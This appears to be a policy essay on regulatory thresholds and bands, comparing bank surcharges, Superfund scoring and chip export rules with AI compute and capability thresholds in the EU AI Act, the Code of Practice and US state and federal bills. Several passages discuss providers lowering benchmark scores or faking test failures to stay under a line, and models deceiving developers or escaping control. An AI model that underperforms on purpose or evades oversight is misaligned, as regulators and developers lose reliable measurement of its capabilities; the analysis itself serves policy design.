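The Federal Reserve makes the largest American banks calculate two scores and applies whichever surcharge is higher. One score follows the international method. The other counts a bank's reliance on short-term funding and usually leads to a higher surcharge. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026) reports that banks' scores under this second method "tend to cluster" near the top of a band, especially at year-end.

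The Federal Reserve first tried to fix this in 2023, when it proposed raising the surcharge in steps of 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.5. Bankers objected that this would bring "death by one thousand cuts", Risk.net reported in *Banks fear G-Sib tweak will increase capital volatility*. The Federal Reserve is withdrawing that proposal, but its March 2026 replacement has the same small steps. Bands on the second score would shrink from 100 points to 20.

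| Second score | Current surcharge | Proposed surcharge |
|---|---|---|
| 229 | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| 230 | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| 280 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 329 | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| 330 | 2.0% | 1.8% |

A bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets now needs $5 billion more capital when its score rises from 229 to 230. Under the proposal, it would need $1 billion more. Banks with scores just below a boundary would need more capital than they do today for the same score, and those just above one would need less.

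The same proposal would replace most of the year-end figures with averages over the whole year. Banks would average daily figures for things they can trade quickly, such as derivatives, and monthly figures for those that are harder to change or measure. According to Garcia and colleagues, a 1992 study of American banks found that much of their window dressing of capital ratios disappeared once regulators made more use of quarterly averages.

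Averaging scores over the year matters because narrower bands do not remove the reason to lower a score at year-end. Suppose banks' scores are spread evenly and each bank can cut its score by 20 points in December. With 100-point bands, one bank in five drops into a lower band and saves 0.5 percentage points. With 20-point bands, every bank drops one band and saves 0.1, so the average saving is the same. Narrow bands prevent a one-point change in score from being worth billions, but they give every bank a small reason to shrink briefly in December. If the score is a yearly average, a bank has to stay smaller for much longer to get the same saving.

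An AI regulator could use small steps and test a model several times a year, on dates the developer does not know. A single test before release resembles the banks' year-end snapshot, since the developer knows when it is coming and can prepare.

If the Federal Reserve adopts its plan, researchers may have trouble isolating the effect of the narrower bands, because the plan would also adjust the score for economic growth and inflation, which have pushed it up over time. Jones Day's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* (2026) reports that the average surcharge would fall from 2.7% to 2.3%. If bunching then declined, the cause could be the narrower bands, the averages or the lower surcharge. The international score would keep its 100-point bands, so some large jumps would remain.

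Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on December 1, 2026 that she expected the Fed to finish the surcharge rule shortly, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). She gave no date. She did expect a vote on a related set of capital rules by the end of the year, according to Schroeder's *Bowman* (2026).

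### A waste-site score with one line

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses a composite score with a single line to choose sites for Superfund, the federal program for cleaning up hazardous waste. Its Hazard Ranking System scores a site from 0 to 100 on the danger from groundwater, surface water, soil and air, and combines the four results. A site that scores 28.5 or more can join the National Priorities List, which makes it eligible for a long-term cleanup that the program pays for. A site below the line can still get emergency work or a state-run cleanup.

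The EPA chose 28.5 because that line would produce a list of about 400 sites, the minimum Congress had required, not because waste becomes dangerous at that score. An AI regulator could set a boundary the same way, by working out how many models its staff could examine properly each year. That would be an honest way to choose a number that science cannot determine, as long as nobody took a score below the line as proof of safety.

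The EPA had already scored 690 sites when it set the cutoff at 28.5, so no owner could have arranged to be on one side of it. This made sites close to the line a fair comparison. In *Does Hazardous Waste Matter?* (2008), the economists Michael Greenstone and Justin Gallagher compared housing near the first 400 sites on the list with housing near the 290 that missed it, and found that cleanups had little effect on house prices.

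A line can surprise people only the first time a government uses it. Owners who know about the 28.5 line still cannot easily change a site's score, because it depends on things like the type of waste, the local water supply and the number of people living nearby, and because government staff and their contractors do the scoring. Some owners have instead gone to court to argue that the EPA scored their site wrongly. AI developers might do the same if they could not adjust a score themselves.

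Having only one line also makes the scores less informative. Once one or two kinds of danger put a site over 28.5, the EPA often leaves the rest unscored, and they count as zero. The published score therefore shows that the site qualifies, but it may be far too low. A regulator that wanted several bands above the first line would have to pay for complete scores.

#### How the score treats one severe danger

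The EPA squares the four results, averages the squares and takes the square root. A site that scores 57 for groundwater and zero for everything else gets exactly 28.5 and qualifies for the list. An ordinary average, which gives less weight to a single severe danger, would give it about 14. The EPA's method makes sense because clean air does not protect people from poisoned drinking water.

This is the generalized mean with *p* = 2. It would raise the uneven model's AGI score from 70% to 79%, whereas *p* = −1 lowered it to 38%. In the invented schedule, the model would move into the band that starts at 75% and face some limits on deployment.

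This method is better suited to finding dangerous models than one that penalizes weaknesses, but it would not replace an override for biology. The uneven model's score rises to 79% because it is very good at six broad abilities, and it would score the same if it knew nothing useful about viruses.

### Chips made to fit export rules

In October 2022, the US government began to require a license to sell China any chip that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and also scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing power. This measure multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can do each second by the number of bits in the numbers it works with.

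Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. The company soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. It later made the H800, a version of its newer H100 that also had a slower connection. Both chips were legal to sell because the rule applied only to chips that met both conditions.

In October 2023 the government dropped the connection speed from the rule, so the A800 and H800 now needed licenses. It also added a measure of density, processing power divided by chip area, and created a lower tier for weaker data-center chips. Companies could sell these chips to China without a license, but had to notify the government first and wait for its answer. Nvidia then designed several products that stayed under the new lines.

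| Chip | What the rule measured | Line | The chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 and H800 | Connection speed | 600 | 400 |
| RTX 4090 D, for gaming | Processing power | 4,800 | About 4,700 |
| H20 | Processing power | 2,400 | About 2,370 |
| L2 | Processing power | 1,600 | About 1,540 |
| L20 | Density | 3.2 | About 3.1 |

The H20, L2 and L20 chips stayed below even the lower tier, in which Nvidia would only have had to notify the government. The government could respond to a notice by blocking the sale, so crossing the lower line carried some of the same risk for Nvidia as crossing the upper one. A reporting line for AI could have the same effect if developers believed that reporting a model would lead officials to restrict it. Reporting is a light duty only if most developers who report can go on to release their models.

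The lower tier reduced what Nvidia could sell without a license. The H800 had the H100's full processing power for AI, while the H20 had about 15% of it. But the rule did not count memory speed, and the H20's memory was faster than the H100's. Fast memory is particularly useful for running a finished model, so the H20 was a better product than its processing power suggested.

The government then stopped relying on the published lines. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 needed a license as well, and Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge for chips and orders it could no longer use. That summer, officials agreed to allow sales again for 15% of the revenue. In January 2026 the government set new limits that, unlike the earlier ones, included memory speed. It said it would consider licenses case by case for much stronger chips, including the H200, if they scored below 21,000 on the processing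 measure and had memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes a second.

Nvidia's response was unusually precise because a chip designer can choose connection speed and processing power in advance. Nvidia also had much to gain, because the line determined whether it could sell a product in a very large market. In AI, training compute resembles a chip specification more than a composite score does, because a developer can set the amount of compute before training.

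### AI models near the compute lines

The compute lines in AI laws, usually at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations, are public, and a company may be able to stay under one with only a small cut in compute. A company that planned to use 1.05 × 10²⁵ operations would have to give up less than 5% of them to stay below 10²⁵. One that planned to use 10²⁶ would have to give up more than 90%, so a developer trying to build the best model would have little reason to stay under the lower line. If models do cluster just below 10²⁵, they would more likely be from smaller companies, or be the smaller models that large companies also sell.

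It would be hard to tell whether developers stay just under a compute line. The French study covered a whole country's firms, whereas few developers train models of this size. Many of them do not publish how much compute they used, so outsiders have to estimate it. If an estimate could be wrong by a factor of two, a model listed at 7 × 10²⁴ operations might have used anywhere from 3.5 × 10²⁴ to 1.4 × 10²⁵, a range that includes both sides of the line.

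A few models just below 10²⁵ would not prove much either, because a company may choose that size to suit its budget or its customers' computers. Researchers could learn more by following the bank study and comparing models close to a line with models further away, before and after a law takes effect. Regulators could help by collecting training plans from developers on both sides of the line, which would show whether a developer had planned to cross it and then changed its mind.

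*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that training compute can understate what a model can do. Test results can also understate it. A model just under a line based on compute or test results may therefore be as capable as one above it.

### Why some firms hold back and others do not

Firms respond to a line when crossing it would leave them worse off. The clearest evidence is that banks already facing a national surcharge, which had nothing to gain from a lower global score, did not make the extra year-end cuts. A developer that already meets a strict standard in one country would likewise have less reason to stay under a similar line in another.

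To stay just under a line, firms must also be able to change the measured quantity without giving up much that they value. Banks can shrink their derivatives for a few days, and Nvidia could slow a chip's connection while leaving its processing power alone, but the owner of a waste site cannot move the local water supply. For AI, this favors measures that a developer can lower only by making the model less useful. A broad composite score may do this better than training compute, provided outsiders run the tests.

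Bands did give firms more lines to bunch under. Banks gathered below several boundaries, and Nvidia designed chips to fit under the lower tier as well as the upper one. But in both cases, crossing even a lower line was expensive. The banks' boundaries were worth billions in capital, and sales of chips in the tier that required only notice could still be blocked. Neither case split one large jump in consequences into small steps.

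The Federal Reserve's plan is much closer to the small steps that the earlier calculations supported, but no bank has operated under it yet. None of the other cases compares the same firms under one line and under several. The evidence therefore supports bands for AI only if each step adds little burden in practice, counting the risk that a report or test leads straight to a ban.

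## Intermediate levels in the European Union's rules

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sorts general-purpose AI models into a lower class with light duties and an upper class with heavier ones. The Act has no threshold for AGI, but a voluntary code adds further levels within the upper class. In practice, a model's class depends mostly on its training compute, although the legal test for the upper class is what the model can do.

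### The classes in the AI Act

The duties fall on a model's provider, usually the company that developed it. They apply only if the model is general-purpose, meaning that it can competently do a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build it into their own products.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model includes no number. In July 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, published guidelines with a figure of 10²³ training operations for models that can generate text, speech, images or video. The law firm Paul, Weiss explains in *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* that the figure is a guide, not a strict rule. A weather model could exceed it and still fall outside the definition because it does only one kind of work.

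| Class | How a model gets there | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the definition | Narrow abilities, or too little training | None under these rules |
| General-purpose, free and open-source | Broad abilities (about 10²³ operations), with weights anyone can use | Copyright policy; public summary of training content |
| General-purpose, other | Broad abilities (about 10²³ operations) | The same, plus technical documentation for officials and for companies that build on the model |
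| General-purpose with systemic risk | "High-impact capabilities", presumed above 10²⁵ operations, or a Commission decision | All of the above, plus testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security |

Article 53 contains the basic duties. The provider has to document how it trained and tested the model, and give this documentation to the authorities if they ask. It also has to tell companies that build on the model what the model can and cannot do. Most of this is paperwork, which suits a low band.

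Article 55 adds the expensive duties. The provider must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce any systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers to public health, safety or society. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the computers that hold it from theft and tampering. Open-source models in this class are not exempt from the documentation duties.

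The two numbers are far apart. By the rule of thumb for training compute, a model with 8 billion adjustable values, trained on 15 trillion words and word-pieces, needs about 7 × 10²³ operations to train. It can run on a good laptop, but it belongs to the same class as a model trained with 13 times as much compute, just under 10²⁵ operations.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The same maximum applies in both classes. A separate part of the Act regulates uses such as hiring, however capable the model is, but lawmakers have postponed some of those rules until December 2027, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act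 from August 2* (2026).

### Moving a model up or down

The 10²⁵ compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Article 51* also lets officials assess them directly with benchmarks, so a model below the threshold could still enter the upper class.

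A provider whose model crosses the line must notify the Commission. It can argue in the same notice that the model is an exception, but it must show that the model's specific characteristics keep it from posing systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, it rejects them and the model stays in the upper class. The European Commission's *Article 52* sets no deadline for the Commission's answer.

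A provider seeking the exception would need evidence about its model's dangers as well as its rank among other models. If newer models are far more capable, the provider has a good argument about capability, because the Act compares models with the most advanced ones. But the exception depends on risk, and a model two years behind the most advanced ones might still help somebody attack a hospital's computers.

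The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the line, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. An annex to the Act lists what it should consider, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a large effect on the European market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Recital 111, part of the Act's preamble, also mentions the model's autonomy and the tools it can access. The Commission has said that these two factors can be decisive for models that power AI agents.

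This power resembles an override, except that officials have to decide to use it. After six months, a designated provider that has new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider the designation.

The Commission does not appear to have designated any model below the 10²⁵ line so far. Its announcements up to late November 2026 seem to include neither a designation nor the list of models with systemic risk that it must publish. It appointed the scientific panel only in June. At the panel's meeting on November 23, members discussed how to begin work on cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026). The panel had also contributed to the questions that the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic about models that escaped containment. Those companies' leading models are almost certainly above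 10²⁵, so the Commission did not need to designate them before asking.

### Risk tiers in the Code of Practice

Providers in the upper class can follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, and providers may show compliance with the Act in other ways. Providers that follow the Code create their own tiers for each systemic risk they identify. They must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the AI.

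Measure 4.1 describes how the tiers work, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) summarizes it. In an invented example, a provider worried about biological weapons starts with three tiers. Models in tier 1 add nothing to a web search, models in tier 2 help a trained biologist work faster, and models in tier 3 can guide a beginner through the whole process.

The tiers have to be measurable, so the provider links them to test results. Tier 2 might start at a score of 40% on a set of laboratory problems, and tier 3 at 60%. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. Otherwise a provider could end the scale at its current model's level and have no plan for a more dangerous model.

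The provider then decides which tiers are acceptable and explains why. It might accept tier 2 as long as the model refuses dangerous questions, and tier 3 only if it also restricts the model to approved laboratories. It must record these decisions and its reasons in its safety framework, so that it cannot choose a standard to suit the results after seeing them.

The provider adds a safety margin to the model's test score. The margin allows for abilities that appear after the test, abilities that the testers failed to bring out, and safeguards that users find a way around. If the model scores 54% and the margin is 8 points, the provider treats the score as 62% and applies the rules for tier 3. The margin works like the buffer that Caputo and colleagues recommend, except that the provider chooses its size.

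Finally, the provider judges whether the risks are acceptable, both individually and together. Measure 4.2 allows it to continue development or release only if they are. If not, it has to add safeguards, restrict the model or take it off the market, and then assess the risks again.

These tiers track danger much more closely than training compute does, and a model can be in a high tier for biology and a low one for manipulation. But each company sets its own thresholds. One provider could start its top biology tier at a score of 60% and a competitor at 80%, so two models with the same score could face different safeguards. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sees every framework in full and can object to a lenient one, but the Code gives it no common scale for comparing them.

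#### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

The Code also has a lighter procedure for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" when compared with an earlier one. The provider compares the new model with a reference model whose risks it has good reason to consider acceptable, usually because it has already assessed that model in full. The new model qualifies if it creates no new kind of danger, scores at most negligibly higher on the relevant benchmarks, and has no known feature that makes it riskier. The provider can then skip some of the work with outside evaluators and does not have to publish a summary of its safety report.

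In practice, this creates a middle level between the Act's two main classes. A company that releases a powerful model and then a cheaper, weaker version of it must do the full work only for the powerful one, even if both used more than 10²⁵ operations. The boundary has no fixed score because it depends on what the provider has already assessed. This helps large companies most, since a newcomer may have no earlier model to use as a reference.

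### The dispute over tiers in 2023

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated AI mainly by its use. ChatGPT came out while lawmakers were still negotiating, and they responded by adding separate rules for general-purpose models. The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) criticizes the compute thresholds in those rules as one-dimensional and as a major departure from the technology-neutral approach of the rest of the Act.

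In the autumn of 2023, negotiators were trying to reconcile the positions of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. One plan set common duties for all foundation models, the large models on which others build products, and further duties for "very capable" foundation models and for general-purpose systems used "at scale". The criteria under discussion for these two categories included training compute, the amount of training data and the number of users.

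Google opposed the plan in an October 2023 position paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*. It complained that the tiers overlapped and lacked clear definitions, so that a developer would not know, for instance, how a general-purpose system differed from a foundation model that was not "very capable". Google wanted to drop the "at scale" tier and regulate general-purpose AI only in high-risk uses, with a code of practice for the most advanced models.

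Google also objected to each of the proposed measures. It argued that two developers could use the same amount of compute even if one checked its data and tested for safety and the other did neither, and that better training methods were letting small models match larger ones. It also argued that a system with few users could do great harm if those users made decisions in an important industry, while millions of people might use another system only for trivial tasks. If there had to be an extra tier, Google wanted models to be placed in it based on performance tests, which it compared to crash-testing a car instead of inspecting the factory.

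Google was right that compute is a poor indicator of a developer's safety work. But the comparison with crash tests is weak, because a crash test measures how well a car protects people, while a science exam for an AI measures only what the model knows. Elsewhere in the paper, Google accepted that capability and risk differ. It also acknowledged that no established tests existed yet, so lawmakers who followed its advice in 2023 would have had nothing to replace the 10²⁵ threshold with.

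The main argument for tiers was that rules strict enough for the most advanced models would overwhelm a university that trained a small one, while rules the university could follow would be too weak for the leading companies. Regulating only high-risk uses would also leave most of the compliance work to the businesses that use a model, which cannot retrain it or inspect its training data. In November 2023, however, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed that companies follow codes of conduct instead.

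The final deal in December kept two classes and the compute threshold. It dropped the "at scale" tier, but the number of users remained one of the reasons for designating a model. Google failed to keep compute out of the law, though it got a code of practice for the details and a legal test based on capability.

### A capability score for the upper class

Two years later, the Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, published a method for applying that test. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) combines several benchmarks into a composite score and sets a threshold on that score. Outside experts wrote the proposal, and the Commission has not adopted it. It is still probably the closest any official body has come to a legal trigger based on a general capability score.

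#### How the score works

Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend six public benchmarks. Two of them test whether a model can work as an agent that fixes real software or builds machine-learning systems. The worked example uses only the other four, on which the team tested 33 models.

The example combined the test results using principal component analysis, a standard statistical method. It first subtracted the average for all models from each model's result on a test and divided by the typical spread, so that hard and easy tests would be comparable. The method then finds the weights that make the models' combined scores differ from each other as much as possible. Because models that are good at mathematics also tend to be good at programming and science, a single number can capture much of what separates a strong model from a weak one. In the example, it captured 69% of the variation.

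The calculation for any new model simplifies to multiplying four test results by fixed numbers, adding the products and subtracting 5.25. The table shows this calculation for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Test | Content | GPT-4o's result | Multiplier | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 73.5% | 2.60 | 1.91 |
| GPQA-diamond | Science questions that are hard for experts | 43.9% | 3.27 | 1.44 |
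| MATH level 5 | Difficult competition mathematics | 47.6% | 2.30 | 1.09 |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | 90.2% | 1.98 | 1.79 |
| Constant | | | | −5.25 |
| **Total** | | | | **0.98** |

With unrounded multipliers the total is 0.99, which Hobbhahn and colleagues use as the threshold in their example. The number has no meaning by itself. They propose that the regulator pick a model it considers borderline and use that model's score as the threshold. This is a practical answer to the problem with open-ended scales such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, because officials can defend "as capable as GPT-4o" more easily than a bare number. Regulators could also create several bands by choosing several reference models, although the study proposes only one threshold.

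The method also partly addresses Katz and Sandroni's objection that the weights in such an index are arbitrary, because it derives them from data. All four tests received almost equal weights, between 23% and 26% each. Somebody still has to choose the tests and the models. Hobbhahn and colleagues also offer a simpler version with equal weights, on which GPT-4o would score 63.8%.

#### Where the score and the compute line disagree

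Nine of the 33 models scored at least as high as GPT-4o. The score would classify some well-known models differently from the Act's compute line. The compute figures below apply the rule of thumb to the sizes that the developers published. For DeepSeek-V3, the figure is based only on the adjustable values that the model uses for each word.

| Model | Score | High-impact by score? | Training operations | Above 10²⁵? |
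|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.83 | Yes | About 3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.11 | Yes | About 8 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.52 | No | About 4 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for efficient training, would have had no extra duties under the compute line, although its model beat GPT-4o on three of the four tests. Meta would have had all the extra duties for its Llama model, which did worse than GPT-4o on every test. This supports Google's earlier complaint about compute. The Llama result is the least certain because it depends on the study's own test runs, some of which went wrong.

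The worst failure involved DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models of early 2025. It came third from last, with a score of −2.66, because it repeatedly reached its output limit before giving an answer. Hobbhahn and colleagues disclose this and describe the example as a proof of concept. But a provider that made the same mistake, or pretended to, would keep its model out of the upper class.

#### How firm the line is

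Hobbhahn and colleagues checked whether changes to the data would alter the ranking of the models. They measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical. When they removed one benchmark, tau stayed between 0.91 and 0.93. At 0.91, only 23 of the 528 pairs of models changed order. With two benchmarks left, tau was at least 0.80. They conclude that the method is robust enough for practical use.

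This is good evidence that the score separates strong models from weak ones, but a legal line matters most for models close to it. Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, scored 0.94 and would have crossed the line with a science test result 1.6 percentage points higher. If each of a model's four results were typically off by 2.5 points, the smallest error the team tried, the total would typically be off by about 0.13, more than twice the distance between Mistral Large and GPT-4o. Hobbhahn and colleagues consider errors of that size large, and averaging repeated runs would reduce them. A regulator would still need a buffer or an appeals procedure for close cases.

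#### Testing in stages

The study proposes a "tiered approach" to save money. The tiers are stages of testing and do not carry different duties. A model that scores under 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further tests. The rest take science and mathematics tests, with cutoffs of 40% and 45%, and only models that pass this stage take the more expensive tests.

Small developers would benefit, since most of them already run the first test. But the early stages give providers more thresholds to stay under. A provider that could lower its model's MMLU-Pro result to 64% would avoid the composite score altogether, however well the model did on everything else. The composite score is harder to manipulate this way because no single test decides the result, and testing in stages loses part of that advantage.

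Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid providers to train a model on the test questions, whether to raise or lower its score, and would rely on statistical checks and whistleblowers to catch violations. The regulator could keep some questions secret. If the regulator got a much better result than the provider with the same method, the regulator's result would count. Hobbhahn and colleagues also expect providers to avoid low scores because customers would think less of the model. But this may not deter a provider whose model is near the line from lowering its score, since it could advertise good results on other tests.

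The benchmarks, threshold and testing instructions would change every six months. By July 2025 the team already thought that OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be a more realistic reference than GPT-4o. As the threshold rose, older models would drop out of the upper class. This fits the Act's definition, which compares models with the most advanced ones, but an older model remains just as useful to an attacker after a competitor releases a better one.

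### The debate over the 10²⁵ line

The Commission can change the compute threshold without a new law by adopting a delegated act. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes this as a duty to update the threshold when necessary. Governments and experts have been asking the Commission to do so since at least the summer of 2025. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported revising the threshold and giving providers a way to rebut the presumption. Some in the industry suggested a threshold of 10²⁶.

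LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that in February 2026 an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and gave low priority to the criteria for systemic risk. The Commission was thus planning to reconsider the threshold before working further on the criteria that could make it less important.

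By April the Commission had still not committed to a change. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ within months, and that the threshold reflected 2023 technology. Lawmakers amended other parts of the Act in 2026, but the Commission's version of the text, which includes changes up to July 27, still has 10²⁵. The Commission still displayed that figure in late November.

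Raising the threshold makes sense if the upper class is meant for the leading models, as the definition of high-impact capabilities implies. It would also let the AI Office concentrate on fewer companies. The case for keeping the current threshold is that a model above 10²⁵ FLOP is no safer than it was in 2023, and better training methods allow developers to do more with the same compute. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that systemic risk in the Act is less a concrete threshold than a stand-in for uncertainty about these models. If so, changing the threshold will not settle what the class is for.

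A higher line would also leave officials just as dependent on what providers tell them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that several advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders in November 2026. They wrote that the heaviest duties depend on providers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results.

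The Act has nothing between its two main classes. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10²⁶ operations, a provider whose model used 5 × 10²⁵ would no longer have any duties under Article 55, including the duty to report serious incidents. An intermediate class could keep incident reports and basic security for such models but drop the most expensive tests. The Commission can move the threshold by itself, but Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act to create a class with its own duties. Until they do, the nearest substitute is the Code's lighter procedure for "similarly safe or safer" models.

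## Intermediate levels in United States laws and bills

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for developers of the most powerful AI models. Each law has two levels. The lower level applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the upper level to those that also have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The compute line is ten times the European Union's line for systemic risk, so a provider whose model took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train has the full set of duties in Europe and none under these state laws. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would replace most of the states' rules with three federal tiers.

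### California's two levels

California enacted its law in September 2025, and AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) contains the full text. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations includes both the original training run and any later fine-tuning, so a developer can't stay under it by splitting the work into stages. A developer is covered once it starts training a model that it intends to take past the threshold.

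| | Any developer above 10²⁶ operations | Added above $500 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Publish the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions | Publish summaries of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement |
| Safety plan | None | Write, publish and follow a safety framework, and review it every year |
| Reports to the state | Serious incidents, within 15 days | Risks from the company's own use of its models, usually every three months |
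| Employees | No retaliation against safety staff who report dangers | An anonymous channel for raising concerns |
| Civil penalties | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

Most companies already publish what the lower level requires before a release. The safety work and the fines start at the upper level. If a developer with $400 million in revenue hid a serious incident, it would break the law, but California could not fine it under the penalty section.

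The law requires each large developer to describe its own thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a "catastrophic risk", but sets no capability thresholds itself. Developers may use several tiers. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or escaping control.

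Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to check whether companies follow their frameworks and would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Governor Gavin Newsom said that the bill "does a little, not enough".

### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's legislature first passed a stricter version of its AI safety law in June 2025. That version would have barred developers from releasing models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). It applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in compute (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026).

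The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does not ban release and uses California's two lines. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that lawmakers also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

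The switch from compute costs to revenue changes which companies have the heavier duties. Suppose a startup spends $300 million on compute and earns $100 million a year. It would have been above New York's original cost line, but it is well below the revenue line in the final law. It has to publish basic facts about its model and report incidents, but it does not need a safety framework.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same two lines. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

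| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit of large developers | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years, with a share of the state's costs | Every year, with a fee |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
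| Whistleblower rules in the law | Yes | No | Yes |

New York also created an office that can write rules, including new reporting requirements. The office could therefore ask for more information without new legislation. California's law gives its Office of Emergency Services no such general power.

In Illinois, the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make the auditor's payment depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the developer has published a framework and followed it. This addresses part of the complaint about California's law, but a company with a lenient framework could still pass, because the auditor does not have to judge whether the framework's thresholds are sensible.

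All three states also define a serious incident narrowly. A developer has to report the theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, only if the event kills or injures someone or causes a catastrophe. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The regulator may therefore not hear about a theft until someone has used the stolen model to do harm.

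John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares the three laws and finds that all of them cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Levi and colleagues call the state laws a patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats them as a national standard in practice. Both descriptions are fair, because a developer needs only one calculation to find its level in all three states but then faces different deadlines, agencies and fees. Michigan and Massachusetts have similar bills, and according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus is forming around published safety frameworks.

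### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

Representative Jay Obernolte of California introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July 2026. The bill starts at the same compute line as the states but adds two higher levels. To reach each one, a company must exceed set amounts for both revenue and spending on AI development, which includes training, security and testing. The totals include the company's affiliates and cover the previous 36 months.

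| Tier | Trigger | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A model above 10²⁶ operations | A public report on each new model; serious incidents reported within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | A public safety framework; a yearly audit; registration and fees; reports on internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Also more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |

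The middle tier's revenue threshold is low, at $50 million over three years, or about $17 million a year, compared with $500 million a year in the state laws. Most companies in this business will find the $1 billion in spending harder to reach, so the bill puts a heavily funded startup in the middle tier long before it has many customers.

Fines also begin in the lowest tier, at up to $1 million per day of violation. Developers would have to report any theft of a model's weights and any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes help with cyber weapons, while the state definitions cover a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without real human oversight.

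#### Audits and verification

The middle and top tiers both involve outside examiners. The auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework, while the licensed body, which the bill calls an independent verification organization, judges whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough.

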